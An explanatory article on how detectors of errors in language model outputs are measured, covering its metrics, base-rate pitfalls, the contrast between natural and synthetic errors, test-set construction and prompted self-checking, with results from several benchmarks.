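# Detecting Errors in Language Model Outputs and How Well It Works on Natural Mistakes

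## What error detection is and how it is scored

Error detection is the task of deciding, without having the right answer, whether something a language model has written is wrong. A language model is a program that writes text on request, such as answers, computer code, summaries or proofs. The model that wrote an output is its generator. A detector is any procedure that labels the output, or a step in it, as right or wrong, or gives it a score. It may be a second model, a small network trained for the job, a program that runs the code, or the generator itself rechecking its output. Wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones, so reading for obvious blunders is not very effective. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes the typical error in systems that answer questions from a database, where the query runs and the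 arithmetic is correct, but the result answers a different question from the one the user asked.

### Three verdicts on one wrong answer

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. A model replies in three steps:

1. 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes.
2. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40.
3. Thirty-five minutes after 15:40 is 16:05.

The correct arrival time is 16:15. A detector might return only the verdict "wrong", a location such as "step 3", or an explanation such as "40 and 35 make 75 minutes, which is an hour and a quarter, so step 3 should end at 16:15". A detector that answered "wrong, because 95 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes" would get full marks if only the verdict were scored, but its explanation would mislead anyone who tried to fix the answer.

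Benchmarks differ in which of these they require. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of worked mathematics solutions, requires the detector to identify the earliest wrong step or state that every step is correct. The earliest wrong step is the natural target because later steps carry the error forward, and it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false step counts as correct.

A model can correctly judge that an output contains an error but misidentify the error, so its explanations need a separate check. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models short modules of code that describe digital circuits, one at a time, and asked whether each met its specification. Of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, 94% named the real defect. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than this average. It labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. Two OpenAI models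 rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal language construct and never mentioned the reset. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o was about as good as two rival models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse than both at saying what the flaw was.

### Detection, correction and selection

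Correction replaces a faulty output with a better one. Selection picks one answer out of several without necessarily determining whether any of them is right. A good detector may be unable to do either, though people often expect it to do both.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, wrote down how detection feeds into correction. Their program compares a model's chemical claims with reference databases and, when a claim fails, hands the model the database value and asks it to try again. Let e₀ be the share of claims that are wrong at the start, r the detector's recall (the share of wrong claims it flags), p the share of those flagged claims that the retry repairs, f the share of correct claims the detector flags by mistake, and h the share of those that the retry spoils. The share wrong afterwards is

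e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r × p) + (1 − e₀) × f × h

The claims that are wrong after a retry are the errors that the detector missed or the retry failed to repair, plus any correct claims that the detector flagged and the retry made wrong. For molecular formulas, 22% of claims were wrong at the start, the detector caught 82% of those (its recall), and the retry repaired 97% of the errors caught. At these rates, missed and unrepaired errors alone would leave 4.5% of claims wrong. The observed figure was 4%.

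Recall on formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) was only 19%, so the team added a second detector that flagged a value whenever the model's repeated answers varied widely. Recall rose to 94–95%, but the final error rate did not improve. For one model, the new detector also flagged 94% of the correct values. It had no database value to supply for the retry, so only 46% of the retried answers were correct.

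A model can also correct an error without detecting it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested models on their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again can remove a mistake that the model never noticed. These are old models. Li also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution incorrect. That tendency does more harm when models repeatedly check and retry their answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognising correct answers with each round, so they kept retrying correct answers and risked replacing them with wrong ones.

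Ranking detectors by how well they select solutions can give the opposite order from ranking them by how well they find errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares process reward models, which score each step of a solution, trained on different kinds of labels. One model learned from automatic labels, based on how often a solution continued from a given step reached the right final answer. Another learned from human judgements of each step. When each model picked the best of eight solutions, the one trained on automatic labels did slightly better, with 65.9% average accuracy against 64.9%. It was much worse at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, where it scored 40.1 against 56.5. The one-point difference in selection is too small to mean much, but the selection scores did not reflect the 16-point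 gap in detection. Part of the reason is that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps, and selection counts those as successes.

### Natural mistakes and synthetic errors

A natural mistake is an error a model made while trying to do the task, whereas a synthetic error is one that a rule, a model or a person put into a text on purpose. On a narrow task, the two kinds can be identical. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a mistake, drew 10,000 synthetic errors at each point of failure, and found nearly all the model's own errors among them. The resemblance is less certain in longer work. Mahmud suggests that a synthetic bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a bug that a model wrote is part of code generated to look right.

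Detectors are used on natural mistakes, but their recall is often measured on synthetic ones, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI checker for published AI papers, uses both kinds. Human readers confirmed 263 of the 316 faults the checker reported, which gives a precision of 83.2% on genuine mistakes. The recall of 60.0% comes from 90 errors inserted for the test, because no one has a full list of the genuine mistakes in those papers. Venkat and Anjali tested one system on both kinds of error. The system uses a score to decide whether to show a database answer or withhold it. When they planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, it withheld between 70% and 100% of each kind, though it had already withheld a third or more of those answers before they were altered. It withheld only 43.7% of the answers the model got wrong by itself,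 so the planted errors overstated its recall on natural mistakes. The gap can be smaller. On the same circuit designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 synthetic ones, so they missed real bugs about three times as often but missed few of either kind.

### The measures

Every measure below except AUROC is calculated from four counts, with "wrong" as the positive class. TP is the number of wrong outputs the detector flags, FN the number of wrong outputs it misses, FP the number of correct outputs it flags, and TN the number of correct outputs it does not flag.

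| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all outputs | Share of all outputs that are wrong before any checking |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of wrong outputs that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged outputs that are in fact wrong |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of correct outputs that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One number that is high only when precision and recall both are |
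| Informedness | recall − false alarm rate | How many points more often the detector flags wrong outputs than correct ones |
| AUROC | P(wrong scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | Chance that a random wrong output gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct one |

Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

Recall means little without the false alarm rate. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 had slightly higher recall than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (98.2% against 96.5%), but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Subtracting the false alarm rate from recall gives an informedness of 39 points for GPT-4.1 and 95 points for Haiku.

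Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing between detectors by informedness, which they call Youden's J. Informedness is zero for any detector that ignores the content of the outputs, whether it flags all of them, none, or a random half. If a generator's true error rate is x, a detector will flag a share of its outputs equal to recall × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x). So if two generators' true error rates differ by 10 points, a detector with an informedness of 0.5 will show a difference of 5 points.

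AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits detectors that give a score, since it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose two wrong outputs have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong output with a correct one, and the wrong output has the higher score in four pairs and ties in one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC so that a tie counts as half, which gives 4.5/6, or 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

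This figure is mostly noise when there are few wrong outputs, so *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) leaves out any test with fewer than 20 positives. A score pooled over many questions also rewards a detector for telling hard questions from easy ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured 0.79 for a verifier of software fixes across all tasks, and 0.75 when comparing fixes only within the same task. The lower figure is the relevant one for selecting among candidate answers to the same question.

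### The same detector at two base rates

If a detector with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, it catches 30 of the 50 errors. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Of its 125 flags, 30 are justified, so its precision is 24%.

Now suppose 620 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. The detector catches 372 of them. It raises only 38 false alarms, because only 380 outputs are correct. Its precision is 372/410, or about 91%.

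| | 50 wrong in 1,000 | 620 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 372 |
| False alarms | 95 | 38 |
| Precision | 24% | 91% |
| F1 of this detector | 34 | 72 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 10 | 77 |
| Informedness of this detector | 50 points | 50 points |
| Informedness of flagging everything | 0 | 0 |

A procedure that flags every output has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). At a base rate of 62%, that is about 77, higher than the 72 of a detector that can tell some wrong outputs from correct ones. This happens because F1 does not include TN, so a detector gets no direct credit for the correct outputs it leaves unflagged. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ReaLMistake benchmark, in which about 62% of GPT-4's answers are wrong. The best F1 among the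 12 detectors tested on GPT-4's answers was 70.9, which is lower than flagging every answer would score.

When errors are rare, a detector can have high accuracy without finding any of them. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate, while the detector above is 88.5% accurate.

Informedness avoids both problems, but the detector with the higher informedness is not always the better one to use. Collot and colleagues compare two judges at a base rate of 8.3%. Judge A has 76% recall and a 15% false alarm rate, while judge B has 57% recall and an 8% false alarm rate. B scores slightly higher on F1, but A scores clearly higher on informedness and is the better choice for estimating error rates. On their 1,000 samples, A catches 16 more violations than B but also raises 64 more false alarms. A team that pays a person to check every flag could reasonably prefer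 B.

The worked example also assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay constant as the base rate changes. This holds only if the mix of outputs stays the same within both the correct and incorrect outputs. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect, in which case recall falls along with the base rate. For the same reason, adjusting for the base rate cannot convert recall measured on synthetic errors into recall on natural ones.

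Papers also differ in what they mean by F1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the ProcessBench "F1" is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on fully correct ones, so a model that flags everything scores zero. Recchia and colleagues compute the ordinary F1 but treat correct solutions as the positive class, so their score measures how well a model recognises correct solutions.

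### What a gain has to beat

The minimum baseline for an error detector is to flag every item, which gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the fraction of items that contain errors. This score is higher than one might expect when errors are common in the test set, so any reported F1 should appear alongside it.

The next comparison is with flagging the same number of outputs at random. Random flagging has a precision equal to the base rate, so the 24% precision in the example is nearly five times chance, while the 91% precision is only about one and a half times chance. The system that Venkat and Anjali audited withheld 43.7% of wrong answers and 35.7% of correct ones, a difference, or informedness, of 8 points. It withheld about 38% of its answers overall, so withholding the same number at random would have caught about 38% of the wrong ones.

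Elaborate methods should also beat a single well-written prompt that simply asks a model whether the output is correct. Mahmud found that asking for the explanation before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three models. A complicated method compared with a verdict-first prompt could therefore appear better only because it asks for the explanation first. A method's individual components are also good baselines. In the database study, a score that combined several checks had an AUROC of 0.624, while one of its inputs, agreement among five sampled answers, reached 0.721 alone. On a second benchmark the figures were 0.566 and 0.749.

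Methods also differ in how much computation they need. In the chemistry experiments, generating eight answers and keeping the best left 21% of formation energies wrong, against 24% for checking and correcting. But Polat and colleagues report that generating eight answers took about eight times the baseline number of model calls, while checking and correcting took about 1.75 times. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote, which needs even less computation, scored 66.2% over the same eight solutions on which the verifier trained on automatic labels scored 65.9%.

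Drawing more samples does not make up for a weak detector either. Iyengar derives an upper limit on the success rate of a system that draws many answers to one question and submits a random one from those its verifier accepts. If the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the success rate cannot exceed tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), however many answers the system draws. The detector in the worked example accepts 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. On a question that the generator gets right 38% of the time, it can raise the success rate to at most 58%.

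## Building a test set of natural mistakes and synthetic errors

Measuring a detector's recall requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Experts can mark model outputs by hand, or a program can compare final answers with an answer key. Researchers can also gather errors that people have already caught, collect the mistakes of weak models, or create errors by applying a fixed rule or asking a model to write them. Each method over-represents some errors and leaves out others, so a detector's score depends partly on how researchers built the test set.

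### Expert annotation

Expert annotation is the most direct way to label natural mistakes, and Kamoi and colleagues used it for ReaLMistake, but it is slow. For one part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and asked two clinicians to assess each of GPT-4's answers. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, or about 300 hours combined at that rate.

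Even then, the experts often could not determine what was wrong. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key, although both could search the internet. Perhaps the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions from their evaluations. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removed many of the hardest cases, so detectors look better than they would on the full set.

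In another part of the collection, experts in law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language) judged model-written arguments sentence by sentence. The published scores also exclude 890 of these 4,843 sentences, about 18%, which were marked as ambiguous because only one reviewer saw a problem.

Annotators' expectations can also affect the labels. After 149 medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who assessed every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the announcement and 58% after it. The others showed no such change, so the drop may be one person's reaction or a difference between the two batches of questions.

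### Labels from known answers

When a question has a known answer, a program can label thousands of outputs as correct or incorrect with very little effort. Test cases can do the same for code. This method only works for tasks with a checkable result, which excludes most essays, summaries and advice. It also labels the solution as a whole, without showing where the error is.

Checking solutions against an answer key doesn't catch bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 corrupt 95 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance, and four of these still ended with the right answer. Answer keys can also be wrong, as may be the case for some of the 97 disputed medical questions. Test cases are usually more reliable, but people still disagree about them. In a set of 648 programming problems, two programmers disagreed with each other or with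 the original label on 32, and a computer science lecturer had to decide.

### Errors that people already caught

Retracted and withdrawn papers are a ready source of serious errors. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the arXiv preprint server, apparently over critical errors. They used a language model to find the 2,190 whose withdrawal notice clearly stated the error, then reviewed these by hand and kept 1,225, which they named WithdrarXiv-Check. They removed, among others, papers whose errors no reader could find from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. About 80% of the papers in the test portion are in mathematics or physics.

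An error gets into such a set only if someone noticed it and the author then admitted and described it. The set therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, as well as those that authors fixed before posting, which were presumably the most obvious. Because both kinds are missing, it is hard to say whether the errors in the set are easier or harder to detect than errors in general.

Some evidence suggests that unnoticed errors are common. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, PAT, that Google offered to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences. In a survey afterwards, 12% of 124 respondents at STOC, a theory conference, and 35% of 733 at ICML, a machine learning conference, said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. These authors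 had missed serious errors in their own papers, but PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, so the survey respondents are a minority and may not be typical.

Unlisted errors also make precision hard to measure. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of papers with errors confirmed by the papers' authors or a retraction notice, and acknowledged that the same papers may contain other errors. If a detector flags one of those, the correct flag counts as a false alarm. Most of the errors in these papers were also made by people, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well a detector finds a model's natural mistakes.

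Detectors can do well on such errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 genuine equation and proof errors from SPOT. A single call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them, while PAT found 90%, or ten more errors. PAT uses the same model but splits the paper into parts, devotes more computation to the difficult ones and merges the reports. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms PAT raised. PAT's last stage can also search the web. Zhang and Abernethy did not allow web search in their test because a model might have found the withdrawal notice.

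The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of detector. Zhang and Abernethy let each model report up to five problems per paper, and two other model calls judged whether any of them matched the error in the author's notice. OpenAI's o3 found the listed error in 48% of 245 papers when both judges had to agree. The figure was 50% with o3 as the only judge and 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini accepted matches too readily. In one case it matched a complaint about an unnumbered equation to an error in equation 13, on the grounds that the two were probably the same equation.

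### Weaker models and fixed rules

Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, combined rule-made and model-made errors in one benchmark, MWP-MISTAKE. They took 535 mathematics problems with correct solutions and produced 3,210 altered solutions by changing each one in six ways: swapping its numbers, replacing numbers with random ones, swapping operators, inserting an unrelated step, reordering the steps, and deleting a step. They added another 1,216 solutions by running three small models on the problems, keeping the solutions with wrong final answers, and having volunteers check that the reasoning contained a mistake.

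One example shows how different natural mistakes and synthetic errors can be. Gerald spends $100 a month on baseball supplies during a four-month season, and wants to pay for them by doing $10 chores in the other eight months. He needs $400 ÷ 8 = $50 a month, which is five chores. The rule that replaces numbers produced a solution containing "32 / 8 = 50", and the rule that swaps operators produced "12 * 4 = 8". Both are visibly wrong without reading the question. Two of the small models divided $400 by $10 and answered 40 chores. Their arithmetic is right, but they did not spread the work over eight months, so a detector has to check the solution against the question to find the mistake.

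Rules are easy to apply and record exactly what changed, but they don't always produce an error. In Gerald's case, the deletion rule removed the line that works out the eight months, but the other three lines are still true and lead to five chores. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that reordering and deleting steps does not introduce an explicit error, yet they label all of these solutions incorrect. These solutions make up a third of the rule-made set, so a detector that accepted all of them and caught everything else would have a measured recall of 67%.

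GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.94 on the small models' mistakes and 0.80 on the rule-made set. Singh and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a small model's mistake spreads over several steps, while a rule changes only one. The gap may also come from the makeup of the sets. The rule-made set includes correct solutions, but the small models' set contains only wrong ones, so a detector could score perfectly on that set by rejecting everything.

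The breakdown by error type avoids some of this problem. These are the scores on grade-school problems:

| Type of solution | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers replaced | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Operators swapped | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated step inserted | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Small models' mistakes | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Correct, unaltered | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

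All three models found replaced numbers easier to detect than the small models' mistakes, although the overall result was the reverse. GPT-4o's average was lower on the rule-made set partly because it rejected correct solutions. All three models had difficulty detecting inserted steps, perhaps because an irrelevant sentence leaves the rest of the solution intact.

A weak model's mistakes may still be easier to detect than a strong model's. A detector that is better at mathematics than the generator can solve the problem itself and compare answers, but this helps less when the detector is the model that got the problem wrong. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of its own wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o scored 0.76 on detection, compared with 0.94 on the small models' mistakes. GPT-4 did about equally well on both, at 0.91 and 0.90. Testing on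 weaker models' mistakes can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector finds on-policy errors, but it doesn't always.

### Errors written by a prompted model

A prompted model can produce subtler errors than a rule can, in almost any subject. The basic method is to give the model a correct text, ask for a version with an error, and check that the error is real. In similar work, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into model-written code by hand.

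Most of the other flawed solutions in FindTheFlaws began this way. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most of them with PhDs, then revised 165 of the 198 drafts so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. For programming, GPT-4 inserted a bug into correct human code. The researchers kept the bugs that test cases confirmed, then chose 325 that GPT-4 had missed when asked to check the code. This selection makes the bugs harder to detect, but GPT-4's recall on them is close to zero by design, so comparing GPT-4 with other detectors on this set would be unfair.

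The law, surgery and Lojban arguments come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had to argue for each of two opposite answers. Because half the arguments defend a wrong answer on instruction, their errors are somewhere between natural and synthetic.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the best result on each set. Correct solutions are the positive class, so the minimum baseline is to call every solution correct.

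| Set | Where the flaws come from | Best F1 | F1 of calling everything correct | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | GPT-4's natural mistakes | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Graduate science | GPT-4 drafts, mostly revised by experts | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |
| Theorem problems | Solutions corrupted by GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Programming | GPT-4's inserted bugs | 0.98 | 0.67 | not scored |
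| Surgery | Arguments for assigned answers | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% |
| Law | Arguments for assigned answers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Lojban | Arguments for assigned answers | 0.90 | 0.55 | 87% |

The largest improvement over the baseline is on the medical questions, the only set made up entirely of natural mistakes. A clinician doing the same task had an F1 of only 0.55 and correctly identified 34% of the flaws. This is a success on natural mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are easier to find than synthetic errors. The medical questions are multiple-choice and come from a dataset published in 2021, so a detector can answer them itself and may have seen them in training. The generator was also older than most of the detectors. And the experts who revised the science solutions were trying to deceive the reader, unlike a model making an honest mistake.

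### Inserted contradictions and withdrawn papers

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same systems on both synthetic and genuine errors. They first had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences in machine learning papers. Some changes reversed a claim in the abstract, while others affected a minor implementation detail, so the researchers looked for a way to control the severity of each error.

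Gemini 2.5 Pro mapped each paper as a graph of its claims, evidence, methods and theorems, with links showing what supports what. A main claim has distance 0, a point that directly supports it has distance 1, and so on. For each distance in a paper, a program picked one point at random, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing it to contradict that point. The program then put the new paragraph into the paper's source file and produced a new PDF. This process turned 257 conference papers into 1,164 altered versions, each with one contradiction.

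They also asked human raters whether 50 of the contradictions read naturally. The raters found that 34% did not flow with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A detector might therefore detect a break in the text without identifying the error. It is unclear how much of the poor flow comes from the method, since any contradiction disrupts a passage somewhat and the raters did not score unaltered passages for comparison.

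Teo and colleagues tested four systems that write conference-style reviews. Their own, MLR, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper in three passes. The other three use OpenAI models. A system got credit for a contradiction if o3 judged that its review had identified it. To test the systems on genuine errors, they used 211 papers of up to 30 pages from WithdrarXiv-Check. For these papers, o3 applied either a strict standard, which required the review to identify exactly the problem in the author's withdrawal notice, or a loose one, which accepted a similar problem.

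| System | All contradictions | Contradictions of a main claim | Withdrawn papers, loose match | Withdrawn papers, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, best of four reviews | 41.0% | 73.4% | – | – |
| MLR, one review | 28.3% | 60.8% | – | – |
| MLR | – | – | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |

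Teo and colleagues' averages do not support their statement that every system did worse on the real mistakes. AI Reviewer found a larger share of the real mistakes than of the contradictions under either standard. AgentReview found three times as large a share of the real mistakes under the loose standard and about the same share under the strict one. The statement does hold if only contradictions of a main claim are counted and they are compared with strict matches in withdrawn papers. Using main claims is defensible, since an error that makes an author withdraw a paper probably affects its main result. But the strict standard is harsh. One paper was withdrawn because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and MLR's review had said that the lemma's correctness was not convincingly established, but the judge did not count this as a match.

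Several other differences could explain MLR's drop:

- **Field.** The contradictions are in machine learning papers, which the systems were designed to review. Most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and physics.
- **Length.** MLR analyses at most ten pages of main text, so it may never have seen an error on page 20. Under the loose standard it found 32% of errors in papers of up to ten pages, 25% in papers of 11 to 20 pages, and 14% in longer ones. The figure for short papers is higher than the 28% that a single review achieved on contradictions.
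- **What the judge knows.** For a contradiction, the judge sees the original and altered paragraphs. For a withdrawn paper, it has only the author's notice, which may be a single vague sentence.
- **The work required.** A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two passages. Finding a gap in a proof usually means working through the proof.

The instructions probably matter too. When Zhang and Abernethy asked o3 directly for critical errors, it found 50% of them under the strict standard with o3 as judge, on a test set that includes these 211 papers. MLR, asked to write a review, found 16%. The models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the instructions, but that difference is larger than most of the gaps between real and inserted errors in the table.

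So this comparison cannot isolate the effect of whether an error is natural or synthetic. A better test would insert errors into correct proofs from the same fields, in papers of similar length, and give the judge equally brief descriptions of both kinds of error.

### How a few wrong labels limit the score

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a perfect detector flags exactly those 50. If the annotators miss five of the wrong outputs and mark ten correct ones as wrong, only 15 of the 1,000 labels (1.5%) are mistaken.

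Under these labels, 55 outputs count as wrong, but ten of them are actually correct. The perfect detector flags the other 45, so its measured recall is 82%. Of its 50 flags, 45 match the labels, so its measured precision is 90%. A detector that misses the same five errors as the annotators would have the same measured recall but 100% measured precision, so it would rank above the perfect one.

In general, let b be the true base rate, m the share of wrong outputs that the labels miss, and s the share of correct outputs that the labels call wrong. A perfect detector then scores

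measured precision = 1 − m

measured recall = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)s)

Under the recall formula, label noise distorts measured recall more when errors are rare. With the same m and s but a base rate of 62%, a perfect detector's measured recall is 99%, because there are fewer correct outputs to mislabel. As generators improve and b falls, the labels have to become more accurate to keep the recall measurement equally accurate.

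A judge that compares descriptions of errors can make mistakes too. Teo and colleagues collected 50 reviews in which MLR had correctly identified the contradiction, and the judge, o3, marked them as correct 86.8% of the time. A system that found every contradiction would therefore score about 87%. If the judge almost never gives credit wrongly, MLR's score of 41% corresponds to a true rate of about 47%.

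### Checks for a test set

At least two annotators should label a sample independently, without knowing the base rate. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Two people who each mark a random 5% of outputs as wrong will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), corrects for this and is zero in this example. Disputed items are best kept and scored as a separate group, because dropping them makes the test set easier. In MWP-MISTAKE, the five volunteers each checked a different fifth of the data, so their agreement cannot be calculated.

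Agreement on the location of an error needs a separate check. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the human label 79% of the time. A detector that sees only the flawed solution is unlikely to do much better, so the 69% in the table above is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

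For synthetic errors, a builder can train a classifier to tell altered passages from unaltered ones without access to the question or the rest of the document. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the alterations leave traces that a detector could use without checking whether the text is right. GPT-4.1's style is one such trace if it rewrites only the altered paragraphs, so it should also paraphrase some correct paragraphs without changing their meaning. If a classifier can still separate the two groups, it is detecting something about the errors themselves. That may be legitimate, since "32 / 8 = 50" is wrong in any context, but it shows that the errors can be detected from the passage alone.

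Every altered item should also be paired with the same text without the error. A detector that flags both versions has not found the error, which is why Venkat and Anjali's figures for answers withheld before any alteration were informative. Natural mistakes have no error-free original, but a builder can sample several answers to the same question from one model and pair a wrong answer with a right one.

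Unaltered versions of the papers can also be used to test the judge. Teo and colleagues took reviews of 26 unaltered papers and had several judges check whether the reviews had caught contradictions that those papers did not contain. The false positive rate was 0.1% for o3 and 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four systems found only about 6% of the real contradictions, so with Gemini as judge, their scores could have been mostly false positives.

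Finally, the set needs mistakes from current models. The natural mistakes in FindTheFlaws come from a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024, and one of the three small models in MWP-MISTAKE is Llama 2, from 2023. Detectors from 2025 did well on many of these mistakes. Current models no longer make many of them, so a builder has to collect and label new ones for each generation of models. The builder also has to record which model made each mistake, so that on-policy errors can be scored separately.

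## Asking a model to check an answer

The simplest detector is a language model that someone asks to look for mistakes. It needs no training or tools, and it works on any kind of text. A minimal prompt, close to one that Kamoi and colleagues used, looks like this:

> Here are a task and a response to it. Decide whether the response meets every requirement of the task. Explain your reasoning, then end with either "The response contains an error" or "The response contains no error".

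A program adds the task and the response to the prompt, then searches the model's reply for one of the two closing sentences. Whoever sets up the check has several choices to make, even with a prompt this short.

The model that checks an answer can be the one that wrote it or a different one. Using the same model is convenient, but if it made an error because it lacked some knowledge, it will probably miss the error for the same reason. Another model may have different gaps in its knowledge, and a stronger one should have fewer.

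The model that generated an answer can check it in the same conversation or a new one. In the same conversation, the answer appears as the model's own earlier output, along with whatever led up to it, while in a new one it appears as text from a user.

The checker can judge the whole answer at once or each step in turn. Checking each step makes a bad one harder to overlook, but also creates more chances for a false alarm.

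Finally, the checker can solve the problem itself before reading the answer, then compare the two results. This suits questions with a short final answer but is less useful for proofs, because two correct proofs may look nothing alike. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, can solve the problem first without being told to.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries on natural mistakes

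In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models with prompts like the one above on ReaLMistake. It contains 900 responses, 420 from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 480 from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They wanted errors that people could agree on, so they avoided subjective jobs such as summarising and created three tasks:

- **Problem writing.** The model writes a mathematics problem and its solution, following a list of requirements such as which kinds of number to use.
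- **Fact checking.** The model checks every piece of information in a sentence from Wikipedia against the evidence supplied.
- **Answerability.** The model answers a factual question, or calls it unanswerable if it contains a false detail or depends on events after a given date.

The errors are natural mistakes, although Kamoi and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke them. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and about 80% of Llama 2's were wrong. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent around 90 hours labelling the responses. One person judged each response and another verified the judgement.

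The table gives recall and then precision on GPT-4's responses, in percent. The models' figures are averages over four versions of the prompt.

| Detector | Problem writing | Fact checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 59.5 / 88.9 | 11.9 / 95.0 | 12.6 / 88.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 / 94.9 | 38.6 / 78.2 | 26.4 / 74.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3 / 73.0 | 83.2 / 62.4 | 79.3 / 65.2 |
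| Human experts | 81.8 / 100 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 86.4 / 95.0 |
| Flagging everything | 100 / 62.1 | 100 / 62.9 | 100 / 62.1 |

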